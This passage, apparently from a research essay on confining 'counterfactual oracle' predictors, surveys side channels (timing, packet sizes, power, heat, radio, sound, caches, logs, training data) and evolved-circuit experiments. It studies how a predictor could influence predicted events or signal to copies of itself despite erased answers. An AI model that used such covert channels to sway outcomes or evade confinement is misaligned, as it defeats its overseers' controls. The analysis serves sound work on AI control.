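where tᵢ is the time spent on bit i and e is measurement error. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can repeat the calculation up to that point for many different messages y, and can estimate how long the next step would take for each. Subtracting the time of a step that really happened makes the remaining totals vary less from message to message. Subtracting the time of a step that didn't happen makes them vary more. The attacker therefore keeps whichever guess leaves the smaller variance and moves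 on to the next bit.

On a 120-MHz Pentium, a full calculation took 0.42 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.000235 seconds, or about 0.06 per cent. Even so, with 250 timings, a correct guess beat an incorrect one about 88 per cent of the time. Random delays don't remove the relationship but increase the number of measurements required, which grows as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings when they vary by 10 milliseconds needs 10 million when they vary by a second.

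Language models can leak information about their responses through the size of encrypted messages. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but not its size. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) points out that the common stream ciphers produce an encrypted message as long as the original plus a constant. According to the network company Cloudflare, an earlier attack used token lengths to reconstruct 29 per cent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 55 per cent, although the eavesdropper could not check which reconstructions were right.

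In *Whisper Leak*, the research paper behind Microsoft's article, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from major providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic using only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. Their score combines the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic with the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier catches. Guessing scores about 50 per cent. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent.

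Most of that success came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100 per cent with sizes alone and 64 per cent with timing alone. Timing did better than size for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends about 18 tokens at once, but still scored only 83 per cent. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could pick out at least 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without false alarms. They cautioned that this extrapolates a long way from their test data. They collected all their results before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025.

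Packet sizes should matter less for a predictor with a causal cut, because if the operators erase an answer before it leaves the machine, there are no packets to measure. But an observer may still be able to measure the running time, which can reveal the answer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that a language model's response time reveals how many tokens it wrote. From that number they could recover the target language of a translation or the category a model had chosen in a classification task. Similarly, if a predictor tends to write more when it expects a company to fail, creditors who time it could guess its forecast even if the operators replace the forecast with a blank page.

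Running time can also depend on how predictable the text is. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026) collects the abstracts of three papers, including *Whisper Leak*. Another covers speculative decoding, in which a service drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them all together. Good drafts save time, so predictable passages come out faster. From this pattern, an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with 78 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the drafting method, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. When the researchers made the model's word choices more random, accuracy ranged from 24 to 99.6 per cent. In the third paper, timing revealed the topic of conversations on open-source systems with more than 90 per cent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, it could distinguish specific messages or reveal the user's language.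 Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute such leaks to the techniques providers use to speed up their servers, which make the timing and size of packets depend on the user's input.

### Power

A logic gate uses most of its power when its output changes. Lecture slides from Tel Aviv University summarise the pattern: a gate that stays at 0 or stays at 1 draws almost nothing, while a gate that switches draws a lot, because it has to charge or discharge the wire and the next gates along. The average power that a gate spends on switching is

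P = C × V² × p × f

where C is the capacitance it drives, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and p is the fraction of clock cycles in which the output rises from 0 to 1. The data affect the power through p. For example, adding two numbers with many 1s in their binary form may switch more transistors than adding 1 to 0.

Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, recorded the power use of a smart card, a payment-card-sized device with its own chip, during 4,000 encryptions. They sorted the recordings by the value of a single bit at one moment in the calculation. On their measuring scale, the average was 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 10 units, so they overlapped heavily and no single recording could reliably show the bit's value. But with about 2,000 recordings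 in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is only about 0.3 units, so a gap of 5 is unmistakable. An attacker can recover the whole key by testing guesses about it in this way.

Kocher and colleagues took these measurements by attaching a resistor and an oscilloscope to the card's electrical supply. Such detail is harder to see from further away because power supplies commonly filter out fast fluctuations, though slower ones can still get through. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes how malicious software can send data out of a computer along its power lines.

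A computer's power use can also affect its timing. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to limit power use and temperature, so a computation that draws more power may also run more slowly. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022), in *Hertzbleed*, used such differences to turn power attacks on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, into timing attacks that work remotely. A power difference too small to notice at the socket may therefore still change when a job finishes, so we can't treat the side channels on this list as independent.

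### Heat, radio waves and sound

Many of the measurements for the other signals come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University, which studies air-gapped computers (those with no connection to outside networks). *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys the ways of getting data out of them. In nearly all of the physical methods, an attacker first infects the computer with malware, for instance through a USB stick. In these covert channels, the malware varies a physical emission in an agreed pattern, and the attacker's receiver decodes it.

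Heat is the slowest of these signals. Almost all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat, but metal and air warm up and cool down slowly. In a method called BitWhisper, one computer heats up and the temperature sensors in an adjacent one detect the change. *xLED* (2017), in a table of rates from earlier papers, lists BitWhisper at 1 to 8 bits an hour, so sending a single letter of text takes at least an hour.

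Radio is much faster. Moving data between a processor and its memory rapidly changes the voltage and current in the wires connecting them, which creates electromagnetic waves. In *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), malware switched memory activity on and off to represent 1s and 0s, and a software-defined radio picked up the signal. Data arrived at 1,000 bits a second from 3 metres away, with 2 to 4 per cent of bits wrong. At 100 bits a second, the signal reached 7 metres without errors. Sending a 4,096-bit encryption key would take about 4 seconds at the faster rate and 42 at the slower one.

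In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) used malware to vary a computer's workload so that it produced low-frequency radio waves, which a phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna received from 2 metres away or more. Metal shielding does not block every signal. *ODINI* (2018) describes sending data out of a shielded room, or Faraday cage, using the magnetic fields that processors create.

*xLED* includes a table showing that malware can send 0.25 bits a second by changing the speed of a computer's fans and 3 bits a second through the noise of its hard disk. Even without malware, a computer makes sounds that depend on its work. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) traced one to the circuit that keeps the processor's voltage steady, where coils and capacitors vibrate as the processor's demand for power changes. On almost every machine they tried, they could tell a busy processor from an idle one by the sound.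 On some laptops they could extract a full 4,096-bit decryption key from it within an hour, if the attacker could get the laptop to decrypt specially chosen messages. A phone could record the sound from 30 centimetres and a sensitive microphone from 4 metres.

The attacker may not need to be nearby. *Synesthesia* (2018) reports that LCD screens make faint sounds that depend on what they display, and that ordinary webcam microphones pick up and transmit these sounds during video calls. In *Lend Me Your Ear*, Genkin, Nissan and colleagues (2022) found that a laptop's microphone also picks up a leak from the processor, though not as sound. The pattern appeared in recordings from the laptop's own microphone and from an electromagnetic probe, but not in those from a separate microphone placed beside the laptop. The signal was strongest near the Escape key, close to the processor's voltage regulator,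 so they concluded that the regulator was probably interfering with the microphone's electronics.

The interference survived the compression used in voice calls. A classifier at the other end of a call was 96 per cent accurate at identifying which of 14 animated news sites the laptop was showing. With 30 popular sites, many of them without animation, accuracy fell to 40 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing. The team also recovered a key used for digital signatures, but only after the laptop had signed 20,000 messages 91 times each, which takes three weeks of continuous signing at roughly one signature a second.

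The table collects the main measurements. The figures for BitWhisper, fan noise and AirHopper (which transmits from a computer's video cable) come from *xLED*'s table of earlier work.

| Signal | What it carried | Distance | Rate, or measurements needed | Sender and receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (Kocher) | Bits of a secret key | Wherever the attacker can time replies accurately | 250 timings for 88% correct comparisons | No deliberate sender; an attacker timing replies |
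| Packet sizes and timing (McDonald and Bar Or) | Topic of a question | Anywhere along the connection | One reply, after training on thousands | No deliberate sender; an eavesdropper with a trained classifier |
| Power use of a smart card (Kocher and colleagues) | Encryption key | Wired to the card | 4,000 recordings | No deliberate sender; an attacker with an oscilloscope |
| Heat, BitWhisper (*xLED*) | Chosen data | Adjacent computers | 1–8 bits an hour | Malware; a neighbouring computer's heat sensors |
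| Fan noise (*xLED*) | Chosen data | A nearby phone | 0.25 bits a second | Malware; a prepared phone |
| Radio from a video cable, AirHopper (*xLED*) | Chosen data | A nearby phone | 480 bits a second | Malware; a prepared phone |
| Radio from memory (Guri, *RAMBO*) | Chosen data | 3 m, 4.5 m and 7 m | 1,000, 200 and 100 bits a second | Malware; a software-defined radio |
| Router lights (*xLED*) | Chosen data | Within view of a camera | 10–1,000 bits a second per light | Malware; a camera or light sensor |
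| Sound of the voltage circuit (Genkin and colleagues, 2013) | Decryption key | 30 cm with a phone, 4 m with a sensitive microphone | Up to an hour | No deliberate sender; an attacker who also chooses the messages |
| Interference in a laptop's microphone (Genkin and colleagues, 2022) | Website on screen; signing key | Any distance, over a voice call | About 30 seconds of audio; 1.82 million signatures | No deliberate sender; the other party to the call |

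### What responds when nobody is listening

Every row of the table involves somebody who has prepared to receive the information. A predictor normally has no such receiver. Radio waves from the memory are part of S in the earlier formula Y = f(M, S, U), but if nothing outside the computer reacts to them, their strength doesn't change Y. They then give the predictor no influence over Y, however many bits a second a spy could have read from them.

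A signal can change the predicted event only if something responds to it in a way that eventually affects the event. That could be a person, a machine or a physical process, and it doesn't have to understand the signal. Bit rates are a poor guide to whether this will happen because they measure how much a cooperating sender and receiver can communicate. Heat has the lowest rate in the table, but many ordinary things respond to it. Fans speed up, cooling systems work harder, and a hot processor slows down. Radio from the memory is more than 400,000 times as fast, but in most rooms nothing will react to it.

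What matters most is whether the receiver has to notice the overall size of a signal or its fine detail. The overall size often meets the condition without any eavesdropper:

- **Running time** has the most responders. People wait for results, other jobs wait in the queue, and software gives up after a fixed delay. A trader who receives a forecast five minutes late may trade at a different price. Even if the operators erase the answer, the next job still starts later.
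- **Total power** affects circuit breakers, cooling and the processor's own clock speed, as well as electricity demand.
- **Heat** affects nearby equipment and the systems that cool it. This could easily matter to a forecast about hardware failures in the same building, and hardly at all to one about an election abroad.
- **Audible sound** affects people. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer describe the noise from the voltage circuit as a faint, high-pitched whine or buzz, if people can hear it at all. Somebody might move the computer, switch it off or call a technician. This is a weak route for most forecasts, though less so for a forecast about what the people in the room will do.

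The fine detail generally doesn't meet the condition. The effect of one bit on a smart card's power use emerged only from thousands of recordings, and McDonald and Bar Or had to train a classifier to learn anything from packet patterns. Radio waves usually don't meet the condition at any level of detail, unless they are strong enough to disturb other equipment. Laptop microphones are a borderline case, because millions of them act as unintended receivers for the interference, but the extra noise is too faint to change what callers do.

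A listener could appear in at least two ways without anyone planning to eavesdrop. One is through machine learning. Suppose a trading firm trains a model on everything it can record about a forecasting service, including response times. If those times help to predict prices, the model may learn to use them, and the firm's trades will then depend on them. None of the experiments above tests this, but they show that classifiers can find such patterns when people train them to do so.

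The other way is through copies of the predictor. Guri notes that the sender and receiver in *RAMBO* must agree beforehand on which pattern of activity stands for which bit. A predictor can't make such an agreement with a stranger, but two copies of the same predictor might interpret a pattern in the same way without one. BitWhisper shows that neighbouring computers can exchange data through heat alone. The receiving copy would need access to its temperature sensors, which is an inward route, and the sending copy would need enough control over its own activity to produce the pattern. A model has little of that control if it only writes text, and much more if it can also write and run programs.

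Where a receiver does exist, the benefit to the predictor depends on how strongly the receiver responds and how uncertain the event already is. In the earlier example with the creditors, a long run raised a company's chance of failure from 50 to 80 per cent and improved the expected logarithmic score by 0.19. If few creditors notice how long the run takes, it might raise the chance only to 53 per cent and improve the score by 0.0018, because the expected score is almost flat around 50 per cent. A weak response matters most when the event is already likely to go one way. If the company already has an 80 per cent chance of failing, the same 3-point rise improves the score by 0.045, about 25 times as much.

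## Listing the effects of resource use, stored records and the decision to compute

People, markets and other machines routinely respond to some side effects, even when no one is eavesdropping. A power company supplies more electricity, an accountant pays a larger bill, and another program waits for the processor. Computer scientists began listing such effects more than fifty years ago, though they were concerned with data theft rather than prediction.

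### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data back to its owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Others use things that almost any program does:

- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a copy, and the program can encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits.
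- **Load on the machine.** The program can alternate between calculating and moving data, which changes how fast other programs run. An accomplice's program measures the changes. They can be as small as you like, so long as they aren't zero, because suitable coding overcomes the noise.
- **File locks.** Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program with permission only to read can therefore send a signal by opening and closing a file that its accomplice keeps trying to write to.

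File locks matter here because read-only access sounds like a safe thing to give a predictor.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical because even sharing processor time involves the supervisor, the software that manages the machine. Lampson proposed masking instead. The customer decides in advance what the bill and the load will be, and the supervisor enforces those figures, slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses if necessary. Masking still requires the supervisor's designers to list every channel first, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

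A predictor's computing bill can change events without the accomplice that Lampson's program needs to leak a secret. For example, if a predictor is forecasting whether a project will finish on time, a large bill could lead the manager to cancel the project. Restricting the bill to a few bits would protect a secret fairly well, but it wouldn't prevent the cancellation.

### Electricity and the grid

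The best measurements of large power effects come from AI training. A training job divides its work among thousands of processors, which calculate at nearly full power, pause together to exchange results at close to idle power, and start again. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, published readings from a large job at Microsoft. The pauses come between about once a second and once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In extreme cases they swing a single data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power drawn by one common processor, NVIDIA's H100, falls by 80 per cent within milliseconds.

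The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size, because swings that match a grid's natural oscillations can amplify them. Most of the energy in the measured swings lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, which overlaps the frequencies at which long transmission lines (below 1) and neighbouring generators (1 to 2.5) tend to oscillate. Choukse and colleagues measured the swings but not any damage to a grid. For comparison, they cite an incident in January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after operators disconnected it. The unit's power swings were about 200 megawatts, smaller than those the largest training jobs might produce, and they caused no serious disruption. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that the severity depends on where the data centre is and how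 quickly the surrounding grid damps oscillations.

Grid operators have seen data centres disturb their networks, but little can be inferred from these cases about what the computers were calculating. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, describe an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second that lasted for months in Northern Virginia and was traced to a single campus. Power converters alone can destabilise a grid in this frequency range, so the software may have played no part. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centres switched to their own generators after a routine fault on the network of PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. PJM (2026) reports that such events affected voltage and frequency across the interconnected eastern grid. The fault caused the switch, which would presumably have happened whatever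 the machines were working on.

According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a model that is answering questions doesn't produce electrical patterns like those of training. A predictor is therefore unlikely to set off grid oscillations while answering questions, unless its operators are also training it. It still uses energy, and Mughees and colleagues note that nobody knows how much a request will need until the model stops writing. Because of cooling and electrical losses, even an efficient site draws 1.1 to 1.2 megawatts from the grid for every megawatt that reaches the computers.

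Electricity prices respond to that total. A wholesale price is roughly the cost of supplying one more unit of power at a given place, so new demand can raise it by bringing a more expensive power station into use or by congesting a line. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) cites a US government projection that, in a high-demand scenario, growth in data centres could raise Texas wholesale prices by nearly 80 per cent by 2027. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that PJM's market monitor attributes 9 per cent of the region's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 to data centres. These figures cover the whole industry, of which one forecast is a minute part. But Texas prices can rise steeply when supply is scarce, so a modest extra load may matter then even if it has no effect at other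 times.

The influence can also run in both directions. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) models computing jobs that move to the times and places where power is cheapest. In the model, these moves narrowed the price differences that the jobs were following. If a predictor's operators schedule its runs this way, the price affects when and where it runs (an inward route), and its runs affect the price (an outward route).

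### A worked example: tonight's electricity price

Suppose the operators ask a predictor whether tonight's regional electricity price will pass a certain threshold. All the inputs are assumptions:

- If people see a blank page and the run is short, the chance is 0.800.
- A long run draws 20 megawatts more while the market is setting the price, and this raises the chance to 0.802.
- If people read the real forecast, some large customers cut back, which lowers the chance by 0.050 after either kind of run.

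The designers fix the message that customers see, which removes the arrow marked with a cross:

```
Without the power arrow

    run → message —✕→ customers → price → score
    message → score

With the power arrow

    run → message —✕→ customers → price → score
    message → score
    run → power draw → price
```

In the diagram without the power arrow, the cut leaves no path from the run through the price to the score, and the design looks safe. The other diagram has such a path, through the power draw. The probabilities show what the cut has achieved:

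| What customers see | Short run | Long run | Effect of the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real forecast | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.002 |
| A blank page | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.002 |

Fixing the message removes the 0.050 but leaves the 0.002. Erasing the answer doesn't help either, because the predictor has already used the electricity by then.

A small incentive remains. With a blank page, an honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.5004 after a short run and −0.4976 after a long one, a gain of 0.0028. But if the chance started at 0.200, raising it by 0.002 would make the outcome less certain, and the short run would score better. A predictor that always ran longer would therefore gain on some nights and lose on others. It would have to match its running time to its forecast to benefit reliably.

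Twenty megawatts is a lot of power for one question. Mughees and colleagues report that a current NVIDIA rack, which holds 72 processors, consumes 190 to 230 kilowatts. Allowing for cooling and losses, the long run would need the equivalent of 70 to 95 more of these racks. No ordinary chatbot query uses nearly that much power, though a search by many copies working in parallel might.

The designers could add the power draw to the cut and score every forecast as though the run had been short. But after a long run, they can observe only the price that the extra 20 megawatts helped to set. They would have to estimate the price without that extra load, using a model accurate enough to detect a 0.002 change in the probability. Checking that model would take a great many nights.

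### Budgets, penalties and shared processors

Power use also affects events through electricity contracts. Choukse and colleagues explain that utilities compare a site's planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A site that strays too far from its plan may have to pay a penalty or reduce its consumption, so an unexpectedly heavy run could slow or stop other work in the building. Choukse and colleagues also propose an automatic safeguard that would monitor power use for dangerous oscillations, throttle the computers, and disconnect circuits if throttling failed. This would protect the grid, but it would also respond to the detailed pattern of a computation, which most surroundings don't.

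Spending has slower effects, which depend on who monitors the budget. A team that spends its monthly budget on one forecast can't buy the next one, and a manager who sees an unusual cost may look into the reason. Lampson noted that a program's owner learns from the resources used if the owner pays for them, but not if the customer pays. For a predictor, charging the customer changes who responds to the cost, but the cost still affects events if the customer then has less to spend on something the predictor is forecasting.

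Contention for processors usually affects the predicted event only weakly, but the effect becomes strong when the event takes place on the same machines. For example, a predictor might run on an online shop's own servers and forecast whether the shop will process its orders by midnight. A heavy computation directly delays the orders, so a long enough one could make a forecast of lateness come true even if the operators erased the forecast unread.

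### Caches, logs and later training data

Bills and delays mostly have their effects during a run or soon afterwards. Stored records can affect people much later, including people who didn't know the run had happened.

Researchers have tested caches more thoroughly than any other kind of stored record. Before a language model answers, it calculates internal values for each token of the prompt. With prompt caching, the provider keeps these values for a while and reuses them for any later prompt that begins with the same text. This saves time and money. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, mentions a 90 per cent discount on reused text in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Providers save more if customers share a cache. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which up to 30 per cent of reuse occurred across users.

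Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent. If the second account got a faster response to this prompt than to one made of entirely new letters, the two accounts must have shared a cache. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings for each kind of prompt and accepted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in a hundred million. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the team reported the results to them.

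Sharing between accounts later reappeared through intermediaries. When Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, each kept accounts separate if customers connected directly. But many customers use OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests under its own credentials, so the provider sees a single customer. Through OpenRouter, Fahey found sharing between accounts at all three providers, including in every test at Groq and 4.8 per cent of tests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenRouter more broadly and found sharing for 12 of 28 models, which carried about a third of the traffic in its sample. The test required no timing measurements because the service reports how many tokens it has reused.

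Erasing a predictor's answer doesn't clear the cache, so another user's request may run faster and cost less because of a forecast that nobody read. The predictor has little control over this if the cache holds only the operators' question, since that text is the same however the predictor answers. It has more control if it can write prompts for other models while it works, because it chooses their wording and each one may leave a cache entry.

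Logs depend more closely on the run. Engineers keep error messages, intermediate text and sometimes a model's internal states to diagnose failures. An engineer who reads the working notes of an erased run may learn the forecast as surely as from the answer. Erasure in a counterfactual oracle therefore needs to cover every record from which somebody could reconstruct the answer. Unusual runs are a particular risk because engineers are more likely to investigate them.

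A record's effect depends on when it is read. If staff first open a log a month after the company's fate is settled, the log can't have changed that fate, though it can still affect later forecasts. If a forecast covers the next decade, someone has plenty of time to read the log before the outcome is settled. The effect of a cache also depends on when it is used, and providers clear caches after a limited period.

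Some records become training data for a later model. Suppose an erased forecast of a company's failure survives in a log that engineers use to train the predictor's successor. The successor may then repeat the forecast to people who act on it, even though the original message was erased. Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it keep no memory between calls. A predictor that learns from its own logs fails that requirement, even if every run starts from a clean machine.

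### The decision to compute

Asking a question can change events before the predictor does anything. Sun and colleagues point out that a reused prompt shows that somebody has already sent it. For example, someone who has a copy of a document can test the cache to discover that another customer has processed it. If the document is a bank's confidential accounts, this may be worth acting on. Colleagues, contractors and anyone else who sees the request may draw similar conclusions without testing the cache.

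This effect is the same for long and short runs, so it gives the predictor no reason to prefer either, but it does affect what the forecast means. A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which somebody asked the question and nobody read the answer. If asking about a bank makes its regulators nervous, that world differs from one in which nobody asked. Operators who want a forecast of the undisturbed world need to exclude the effects of the whole act of computing, which erasing the answer doesn't do.

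Once a run has started, the operators may learn something from a delay, a refusal or a crash even though they never see an answer. Suppose that half of all companies in a group will fail, and that failing companies have longer and messier accounts, which make the predictor run out of memory. It crashes on 10 per cent of the companies that will fail and on 2 per cent of the others. When the operators see a crash, the chance that the company will fail is

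0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.83

Shareholders can infer a fairly strong forecast from the predictor's crash. If they respond by selling their shares, the crash has also affected the company. A cut that replaces the answer with a blank page needs a rule for cases where there is no answer to replace, and many designs don't include one.

Crashes and refusals can also distort the score without affecting events. If the operators leave unfinished runs out of the average, a predictor that tends to crash or refuse on difficult questions will look more accurate than it is. Anyone checking whether the predictor influences events needs to separate this distortion from real influence, because both can improve the score.

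### When other people anticipate or copy the computation

People can also act on a computation before it happens. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and how much it buys depends on the demand it expects. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Some of that money pays for electricity that future computations will use. A computation can't change the price that an earlier auction set, so a predictor that considers only what its actions cause has nothing to gain by trying to influence that price. One that reasons as SilentCal's oracle might about its imagined twin could think it has something to gain, because it may treat its own choice as settling what a good forecaster would have expected it to do.

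Copying is a more practical concern. A trader who has the predictor's weights and can guess the question can run a copy and trade on its answer. The trader would still have much the same forecast if the operators erased the original's answer and sealed its machine in a metal room, because the causal path runs from the program both machines share, through the copy's answer, to the trader and then to the price. If the trades help the forecast come true, training that scores the original against the actual outcome will reward the shared program for an effect that the original's message did not cause.

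## Experiments in which selection found physical routes nobody had planned

Training that rewarded a predictor for trades based on a copy of it could be an instance of case (c), where selection alone favours a side channel. Selection here means any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some versions of a system over others according to a score. Engineers have applied it to real hardware several times and got systems that depended on physical effects missing from the engineers' designs. The clearest examples are electronic circuits from the 1990s and early 2000s, which were too simple to plan anything.

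### A circuit that told two tones apart without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by writing new bits to its memory. The experiment used only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could apply a logical function such as AND or OR to signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

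The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. One cycle lasts 1 millisecond at 1 kHz and 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz, while a cell reacts in a few nanoseconds. An engineer would normally time the cycles with a clock or a few extra components. Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task was impossible.

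The search used a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding. It began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the actual chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| k₁ × (total over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total over the 10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes in each. One test took five seconds, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

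The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by only 0.7 per cent, but that difference was necessary. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with equal constants a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson chose the constants so that such circuits would score zero.

The score also had to reward slight progress. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a digital 0, and those experiments failed. With the averaged voltage, the best circuit improved as follows:

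| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts for both tones, scoring above zero only because of noise |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
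| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

Thompson remarks that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's makers meant its cells to be fully on or fully off, but the cells' transistors can also take voltages in between, and the score did not penalize circuits for using them.

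### The cells that the circuit diagram left out

Thompson then worked out which parts of the final circuit mattered, using a method much like checking a causal diagram. Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that reached the output, assuming that every input to a cell could affect what the cell produced, even where the cell's logical function implied that it couldn't. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. According to the diagram, the rest could not affect the output.

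A program then picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. At the end, 32 cells were still free, including some with no path to the output.

Thompson shaded these cells grey. Fixing one of the grey cells in the top-left corner caused only minor faults, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, but fixing the one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance. Two working connections passed through that cell, but no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that the grey cells were affecting their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

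The path analysis was correct for its diagram, but the diagram showed only the connections that the chip's makers had intended. A proof that a predictor has no control incentive can fail in the same way, even when the designers err on the side of treating the drawn arrows as relevant.

The interventions could also miss small effects. The program used longer measurements than the original search did, but it still missed the influence of individual cells in the top-left corner, and the circuit was noticeably worse once the program had held them all constant. Thompson had to settle these cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Testing a predictor's side channels one at a time could likewise miss a substantial combined effect if each channel's own effect is too small to detect.

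The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During the search the chip's case had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output in each case began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Temperature was an inward route here because it changed what the circuit did, but it did not help the circuit perform its task.

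### An oscillator search that produced a radio

In the next case, an inward route did raise the score. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, which stores and releases charge, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one. The search could use ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

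A network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet, so preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation gave selection nothing to act on. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. Signals above 60 Hz received an additional reward, which grew as their frequency approached 25 kHz and became steadier. The 60 Hz minimum was meant to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

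Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory rather than oscillating. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass for oscillation.

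Nobody had installed an aerial, but the search had connected the input of these circuits to metal tracks on the printed circuit board that acted as one. The tracks led to an open switch, which lets almost no current through, so the faint voltages that radio waves produced in the tracks didn't drain away. The same arrangement made many of the circuits sensitive to people. When someone brought a hand close, the output voltage rose and stayed up until the person moved away or touched something earthed. The only stray signal Layzell had anticipated and blocked was the mains hum, so the radio waves got through.

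In other experiments, the measuring equipment became part of the circuit. Some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been their path to 0 volts. Its resistance was 10 million ohms, so the current through it must have been tiny. A computer simulation confirmed this explanation, as the simulated circuit worked if it included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope.

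Another oscillator ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron from the mains at a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, yet the circuit apparently responded to the tiny disturbance that remained. When Layzell reloaded the circuit onto the board, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the switches were set in a different order during loading. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit relied on some initial condition, perhaps a stored charge, that only one loading sequence created. A test that reloaded the circuit before each trial would have found no difference between having the iron on and having it off.

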